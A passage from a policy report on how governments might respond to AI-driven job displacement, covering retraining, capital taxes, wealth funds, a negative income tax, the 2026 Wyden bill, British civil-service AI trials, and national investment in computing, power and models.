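A review by Katz and colleagues (2022) found that American government retraining programmes had mixed results, with few cases of large and lasting gains. Programmes aimed at particular industries did much better, and their graduates' earnings rose substantially and stayed higher. These programmes screen applicants, teach the skills that local employers need and provide practical support. But they may not work as well for millions of people at once, because they select their students and fill known vacancies.

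Trade Adjustment Assistance also paid for training, which raised participants' wages and earnings over the next decade, though the effect on annual earnings had faded by the end. The economist Benjamin Hyman suggests this was because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If he is right, fast AI progress would favour short, repeatable courses over a single long one. A government could begin by funding and evaluating more of the industry programmes, since the United States spends a smaller share of GDP on training and employment services than other advanced economies, at less than a fifth of the average.

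A permanent shortage of jobs would require a different response. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government could pay people to care for children and older people, because some of that work requires little training or equipment. An ageing population will need more care whether AI progresses slowly or fast, so this measure is more likely than most to be useful in both cases.

### Taxing capital and sharing ownership

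American tax law already favours machines over workers. New equipment faces an effective tax rate of around 6 per cent, whereas abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing somebody by roughly 15 per cent. A government could narrow the gap by taxing capital more or labour less. Cutting payroll taxes would protect jobs, but it would also reduce funding for pensions and health insurance.

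Governments could raise taxes on profits and investment gains through existing systems, but investors could move their money abroad. A tax on computing power or AI use would target the technology directly, and some supporters want it partly to slow AI down. If AI displaced few workers, such a tax would mainly discourage the use of a helpful tool. Officials would also struggle to define an AI company once most companies use AI.

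Consumption taxes have an advantage for a government that is unsure how fast AI will progress. If AI makes its owners rich before Parliament acts, the government can still tax that money when they spend it. It could exempt a moderate amount of spending to avoid burdening poorer households.

A public wealth fund buys shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them part of the returns, but it takes a long time to build. To pay 50 million adults £1,000 a year from a 4 per cent return, a fund would need £1.25 trillion. A government that invested £25 billion a year and reinvested the returns would take 28 years to reach that amount. If it started the fund only after mass job displacement, the payments would therefore start decades late unless it gave the fund existing assets or required companies to hand over shares.

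The timing of purchases is also risky. A fund that put £10 billion into chip makers at the start of October 2026 would have lost about a quarter of it by the end of November. If the government had borrowed the money, it would still owe the full amount. Buying slowly across the whole market reduces this risk, though much of the gain from AI may go to companies that have not yet sold shares to the public.

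A universal basic income pays everyone regardless of need. According to Dynan and colleagues, paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and debt interest. Paying the same amount only to 8.5 million displaced workers would cost $128 billion, but officials would have to decide who qualified.

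Studies of smaller cash payments have found small to moderate reductions in work, but these results may not show how people would respond to a large permanent income. *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, states a common objection in its title. That objection is weaker if there are too few jobs, although people may want work for reasons other than money. In a survey of 12,000 Americans who were asked to imagine a future with very few human jobs, 39 per cent preferred a guaranteed public job and 31 per cent preferred a universal payment.

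### The assessments from Google DeepMind

In July 2026, two economists at Google DeepMind assessed eleven of the possible policies in *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026). They considered whether each would give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, work across different scenarios and be feasible to introduce. They concluded that society already has the tools to manage the transition, but that some of the policies are much easier to introduce than others. The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, presents such work as a way to start discussion and not as Google's official view.

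A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies across futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, with targeted support for industry.

Under a negative income tax, people who earn less than a set amount receive money instead of paying tax. Suppose the government guarantees £8,000 a year and withdraws 50p for each pound earned. Somebody with no earnings would receive £8,000, somebody earning £10,000 would receive £3,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached £16,000. Spending would rise automatically as people lost their jobs, so the policy could respond to fast displacement without a trigger. But it would cost money even if AI displaced nobody, because people on low wages would still qualify. Losing half of each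 extra pound might also discourage some of them from working more.

The recommendation is based on an automated evaluation by multiple software agents. This method compares many policies quickly, but it provides much weaker evidence than a trial or a budget estimate. Google would also pay some of the taxes on capital or AI use that other economists have proposed, so its employees' ranking of the options needs an independent check.

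Dynan and colleagues, who work at Harvard University and the Brookings Institution, also favour policies that would be useful in several scenarios, but they would start smaller, perhaps with a limited, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance or modest purchases of shares. A government could expand either if workers were displaced. They did not examine a negative income tax, so their work isn't evidence against it. They also did not calculate what their early measures would cost if displacement never happened, though they think the cost might be small.

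Jacobs and Imas's tests of durability and feasibility are useful for any of these instruments. The table applies them, mainly using evidence Dynan and colleagues collected, and also shows how hard each instrument would be to reverse.

| Measure | If new jobs appear | If jobs stay scarce | Can it wait for a trigger? | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Useful | Useful until they run out | Yes, if the payment system is ready | Easy |
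| Wage insurance | Useful | Little use | Yes, after a small trial | Easy |
| Retraining | Useful if employers help to design it | Little use | Partly, because courses take time to build | Easy |
| Negative income tax | Useful to low earners | Useful | It needs no trigger | Hard |
| Higher tax on capital | May deter investment | Raises money where incomes are growing | Yes | Moderate |
| Public wealth fund | Modest benefit | Useful if it is already large | No, because it takes decades to grow | Hard |
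| Basic income | Very expensive | Useful | Yes, but only with the money to pay for it | Hard |

No measure in the table is best in both futures. Cheap, temporary support for people between jobs is the easiest to justify now. The measures that would matter most if work disappeared would also be the hardest to withdraw if jobs remained.

Lowering the pension age before jobs have disappeared would be another costly mistake. Dynan and colleagues suggest it to free jobs for younger people if there is a permanent shortage. If the shortage never came, the country would lose experienced workers and pay more in pensions, and a later government would have to raise the age again for people who had already planned their retirement.

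Waiting also has a political risk. If AI makes a small group of owners much richer, they may become powerful enough to block higher taxes on capital. Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest passing some laws early, with automatic triggers. Wage insurance and training could begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and share purchases if capital's share of national income rose above a set threshold.

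### What legislators proposed in 2026

In July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging policymakers to start work urgently on the policies they would need (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The number of signatures shows that concern is widespread among experts, but governments can't use it to decide which policies to choose.

The most detailed proposal in the US Congress is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced on 23 October. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance, cover more kinds of worker, and create an allowance for jobseekers who would otherwise receive nothing, including gig workers. Wyden also released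 a draft proposal to tax data centre operators to help fund support for workers.

The bill includes a dormant measure of the kind Dynan and colleagues describe. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The extension would cost nothing until unemployment reached that level, and it would also help in an ordinary recession.

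However, AI could displace millions of people without triggering the 52-week benefit. In Dynan and colleagues' worst scenario, unemployment rises by only two percentage points, because many people stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. If the rate started at 4.5 per cent, it would reach 6.5 per cent, which is too low to start the benefit. A trigger based on the share of working-age adults in employment would also account for people who had stopped looking.

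A dormant law also depends on a system that can pay benefits correctly. When the United States expanded unemployment insurance during COVID-19, the system made many errors and lost money to fraud. Congress could delay longer benefits until unemployment rises, but states need to modernise their payment systems in advance.

Another part of Wyden's bill, called Transition Wages, would support people who lose their jobs to AI while they study or retrain. Officials would have to show that AI caused the job loss, which may be impossible when a company reorganises, cuts costs and buys new software in the same year. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by recommending better support for people who lose a job for any reason. That would cost more, but it would also help people who face the same household expenses after losing work for other reasons.

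Other members of Congress have introduced bills that would mostly create training programmes (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). Two senators, one from each party, have pressed for better data on AI and work (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). Better data would cost little and make any trigger more reliable. Britain has already created the AI Economics Institute for this purpose.

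AI companies have made their own proposals. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) matches its recommendations to the severity of the disruption. It starts with measures such as expanded unemployment insurance and reserves new taxes, basic income and wealth funds for unprecedented unemployment. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research that includes large trials of public policies. These trials could supply evidence that governments lack if independent researchers design them and publish the results whatever they show.

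Wyden's bill has better prospects than when he introduced it, because the Democrats won control of Congress in November. It would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

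## Preparing the state to use AI and secure its benefits

Most of these measures depend on government offices, many of which have barely begun to use AI. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, argues that a government in this position can neither oversee AI properly nor gain much from it.

### The gap between government and business

Forethought reported that private job advertisements in the United States were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were even further behind. Job advertisements are a rough measure of AI use, because many companies hire people to build AI, which most agencies never need to do.

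Most of the obstacles to using AI in government are older than AI. Agencies have sensitive data in incompatible formats, outdated computers, slow procurement and too few technical staff. Officials also risk blame if an experiment fails and get little reward if it succeeds.

Forethought expects the gap to widen. If the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, an agency that stays a year behind will use AI with a tenth of that horizon. Today that would mean 4 hours instead of 40, and in a year 40 instead of 400. The lag would matter most to a cyber agency, whose opponents use the best models available.

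A state can do some of the work of governing AI without using it widely, but not all of it. Britain's AI Security Institute can test the most advanced models even though most civil servants use AI for little more than drafting and summaries. But one expert body can't do the work of every tax office and benefits tribunal, and these will face companies and citizens who use AI to prepare their cases. Forethought also worries that an agency that uses AI well may gain power within the state by taking over work from agencies that can't keep up.

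Its most persuasive argument is that a state that delays adopting AI may later have to adopt it in haste. Suppose a ministry runs 50 services and has enough specialists to add AI safely to ten of them a year. If it starts in January 2027, it will finish at the end of 2031. If it does nothing until a crisis in 2031 and ministers then demand all 50 within a year, 40 will go live without proper testing. Some tools bought in 2027 will be obsolete by 2031, which is a reason to delay buying them but much less of a reason to delay training the people who test them.

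Rushing now would also be dangerous, as the American experience with DOGE suggests. Forethought warns that whoever controls a government's AI systems could see private data or influence decisions in ways that are hard to detect. Unreliable systems could fail in important services, and rival countries might respond by speeding up their own adoption. Forethought recommends letting agencies reuse each other's security approvals, paying specialists more, and separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate the companies selling it. It favours a few strong, simple safeguards, because agencies tend to drop burdensome ones in a crisis.

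In case adoption stays slow, Forethought wants standby teams of outside experts who could join the government at short notice. These teams would cost little, but they would still need help from staff who know how the old systems work.

### What British trials have measured

The most careful British evaluation comes from the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that suffered the cyberattack in November 2026. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) studied an AI assistant built into office software. The department gave the assistant to 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025, then surveyed users and a comparison group of 2,535 people without it. After adjusting for differences between the groups in jobs and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that the assistant saved users 19 minutes a day, about 4 per cent of a 7.4-hour day.

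The true figure could well be lower, because staff volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, they estimated all the timings themselves, and nobody had measured their work beforehand. The UK government publicised a figure of 26 minutes a day from a larger trial of 20,000 civil servants, but that trial had no comparison group.

An office can save time without getting more done. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked staff who held its 1,000 licences for the AI assistant to keep diaries. It counted time spent on AI output as lost if nobody used the output. Written tasks took a little less time with the assistant, but scheduling and making images took longer. The department found no evidence that the savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without the assistant had not noticed any improvement.

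The difference matters when a department decides whether to pay for licences. Nineteen minutes a day is about 70 hours over a 220-day working year. At £25 an hour, that time is worth roughly £1,700 per person if staff use all of it well, but only £350 if they use a fifth of it well.

Benefits are also uneven across government. In the annual staff survey, 27 per cent of civil servants said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 57 per cent at the technology department, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. Bowie (2026) reports in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that savings were lowest in departments with many frontline staff. A job centre adviser, for example, may have appointments all day whether or not AI writes the emails. The pensions ministry left job centres out of its trial.

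Justice Transcribe, an AI tool made for probation officers, records and summarises their meetings with the offenders they supervise. More than 12,000 officers have it, and they had used it for over 1.5 million meetings by mid-September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. Officers told the National Audit Office that they spent less time on notes and produced better records.

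The time this tool saves is much less certain than its use. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports 200,000 hours saved over the first 1.2 million meetings, based on an assumed ten minutes per summary. The National Audit Office estimates 450,000 hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*. That would give each officer about one extra working week a year, which is valuable but would not transform the service. Nobody has published a comparison with officers who lacked the tool. A faulty summary could also do lasting harm. New Law Journal reported that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants research on transcription in the justice system to cover accuracy, fairness and confidentiality.

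None of this supports the government's claim that digital technology, including AI, could save the public sector £45 billion a year. The Institute for Government, a London research organisation, calls the basis for that figure "ambiguous at best" in its annual review, *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (Keenan, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026). For comparison, HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) puts departments' efficiency gains from every source, including the health service, at £9.2 billion.

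The Copilot trials are also old by the standards of AI. When they ended, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an AI agent could do for an office in 2027, though they are more useful for judging how easily an office can waste the time it saves.

### Preparations worth making at either pace

Better data and newer computers are useful even if AI hardly improves. In March 2025 the British government was still using about 80 old systems with a critical level of cyber risk, according to Keenan and colleagues. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 62 per cent of public bodies said that poor access to good data made it hard to adopt AI.

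Bowie recounts a pilot described by Anthony Finkelstein, a former government scientific adviser, in which the AI performed well. But to use it in a live service, officials would have had to change several connected systems, and nobody could say what would break or who was responsible for the risk. Future AI may make it much cheaper to rewrite old software, which is a reason to delay some rewriting. But officials still have to make decisions about the data, such as which of three conflicting addresses is correct and who may see it, and they can start now.

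Technical staff are also useful however fast AI progresses, though their work may change. In 2025, digital and data specialists made up 5.3 per cent of the civil service, and the government wanted to raise that to 10 per cent within five years. In a civil service of about 525,000, that means roughly 25,000 more specialists, of whom a new apprenticeship scheme aims to supply 2,000. If AI writes most software, departments will need fewer programmers, but they will still need people who can specify what a system should do, test it and tell a good product from a bad one. They also need senior officials who understand the work, but in December 2025 only seven of the main departments had a digital leader on their executive committee.

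When departments buy AI, they should make sure they can change supplier. *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, says the public sector depends on a few large companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir. The committee found the government "worryingly comfortable" with this.

Jack Perschke, who runs an AI company, told Bowie that departments should build shared infrastructure that lets any of their tools use any supplier's model. A department with 30 tools and three suppliers would then maintain 33 connections, one for each tool and supplier, instead of 90 separate links between them. Perschke's company could profit from this advice, and the shared system could become hard to replace. The department would also have to retest all 30 tools whenever it changed models, because a new model makes different mistakes.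 Even so, the ability to switch models is useful if progress is fast, because better models keep appearing, and if it is slow, because suppliers then compete mainly on price.

Assigning responsibility for automated decisions is the cheapest of these preparations and the easiest to neglect. The Post Office used evidence from accounting software that turned out to be faulty to prosecute people who ran its branches. Xavier argues that a public body cannot pass its responsibility to a supplier, and wants every high-impact project to specify who can review and override the system. Generative AI makes review harder because it may answer the same question differently the next day. Departments should therefore record the information the AI received, the model version, the AI's answer and the name of the official who accepted it.

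Decisions made with AI need more checking when a mistake would do more harm. The pensions ministry uses a tool to find letters from people who may be at risk of harm. Suppose 100 of 100,000 letters come from such people, and the tool flags 95 of them along with 1 per cent of the rest. Staff have about 1,100 letters to read first, and each false alarm takes them a few minutes. If the ministry instead used a tool with the same error rate to stop payments automatically, it would wrongly cut off 999 people.

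Governments also need to prepare for citizens who use AI. An official who spoke to Bowie under a pseudonym expects companies to use AI to find every benefit a person is entitled to, in return for a share of the money. If a million people were each missing out on £2,000 a year and half of them began to claim, spending would rise by £1 billion a year. The claimants would already be legally entitled to this money, so the sensible response is to budget for the extra spending and offer a free version of the service.

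### Bets on computing, power and models

Governments are also considering much more expensive ways to secure the benefits of AI, and the value of these depends heavily on how fast AI develops.

| Investment | If progress is slow | If progress is fast | If good models become cheap | If a foreign supplier cuts access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Chips last longer, but demand may be low | Demand is high, but chips date quickly | Fewer chips can do the same work | Can run downloaded models |
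| Power supply | Other customers can use it | Removes one of the slowest obstacles | Other customers can use it | No direct help |
| National model | Stays near the frontier for longer | Falls behind unless spending grows enormously | Adds little to what anyone can download | A fallback under national control |
| Guaranteed foreign access | Worth a modest price | Worth a high price | Worth little | Works only if the supplier's government allows it |

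A government should decide what it will use computing capacity for before buying it. If the computing needed to provide a given level of AI help fell to a third each year, chips that served 10,000 officials in 2027 could serve 90,000 at the same standard in 2029. But if those officials started using agents that work for hours on each task, the government might need more chips. Renting is usually safer than buying while demand is so uncertain. The exception is a small amount of capacity for testing models and running essential services, which the government should own so that a foreign company could not withdraw it.

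Power lines are a safer investment than chips, but they and the data centres they supply have to be built somewhere. On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

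These votes took place where the issue had become contentious enough to reach the ballot, so they do not measure national opinion. They do show that a national government can fail to get the data centres it wants. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to President Trump, credits his administration with clearing energy bottlenecks through executive action and changes to federal rules. Those measures may speed up grid connections, but they do not give residents a reason to support a data centre near them.

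A government that assumes fast progress should therefore plan for some proposals to be refused. If half fail, it needs to start with ten to get five. It could also make proposals easier to accept, for instance by requiring operators to limit their water use and to pay for new power lines even if they close early. The power line requirement matters most if progress is slow, because local customers might otherwise pay for lines that nobody needs.

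National models are the hardest of these investments for a middle-sized country to justify. Suppose training a model as good as today's best costs £1 billion, and the price of staying at the frontier triples each year. Three annual models would cost £1 billion, £3 billion and £9 billion, or £13 billion in total. If better methods cut the cost of matching today's best model by two-thirds each year, a country that waited two years could match it for about £110 million.

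The cheaper model would be two years behind. If time horizons doubled once a year, its horizon would be a quarter of the frontier's, which is enough for many public services. If they kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about a hundredth. Fast progress therefore makes a national model much less competitive with foreign ones, though it could still do everything today's best model does.

The official Bowie interviewed prefers the French approach, which combines models from the French company Mistral with Albert, a government AI system connected to public computers. European models lag the frontier by six to twelve months, so at the current doubling time, their time horizon is between a third and a tenth of the frontier's.

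A country mainly worried about losing access can get much of the protection of a national model by keeping a downloaded open-weight model ready on its own computers, since no supplier can withdraw that copy. But the country would know less about how the model was trained, and Forethought warns that officials may come to rely on systems that somebody has subtly shaped to favour an agenda. A national model offers more control over training and keeps skilled people in the country. Whether that is worth the extra money depends on how sensitive the model's uses are.

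An agreement with a foreign supplier could reserve computing capacity, require notice before the company withdraws a model, and place a running copy in a domestic data centre. But the company's own government could still order it to cut off access, so a ministry also needs a fallback. If AI were worth £500 million a year to public services, and there were a 5 per cent chance each year of losing access for six months, the expected loss would be £12.5 million a year. A fallback that preserved 60 per cent of the value would save £7.5 million a year on average, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that. If fast progress made AI worth £5 billion a year, the fallback would be worth up to £75 million a year. It could be worth even more if the services no longer had enough staff to work without AI.

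### What a middle-sized country can do

The United States can reasonably bet on having the best models, because its companies already make them and it has most of the world's AI computing capacity. Its government's main difficulties are finding sites and power for data centers and getting its own agencies to use American companies' AI products. China has frontier developers too, but American export controls restrict its supply of chips. According to Negele and colleagues, it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is trying to build its own supply chain. Domestic chips are valuable to China at almost any pace of AI progress, because it cannot rely on buying foreign ones.

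Britain, or any single EU member, could spend heavily and still depend on foreign companies for the best models. Pooling money with neighbours would help, but Negele and colleagues describe the EU's current programmes as under-resourced and scattered across institutions, and the need for consensus slows its decisions in a crisis. They warn that investing too early could be as big a mistake as failing to secure access. They want Europe to work out which capabilities it can buy from partners and which it has to control itself.

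A government can decide which services need a domestic fallback by considering what would happen if they lost access to AI tomorrow. A tax office that uses AI to draft letters would send them late, but a hospital that uses it to read scans might have to turn patients away within a day. A middle-sized country could buy the best foreign model for both and pay for a tested domestic fallback only for the hospital.
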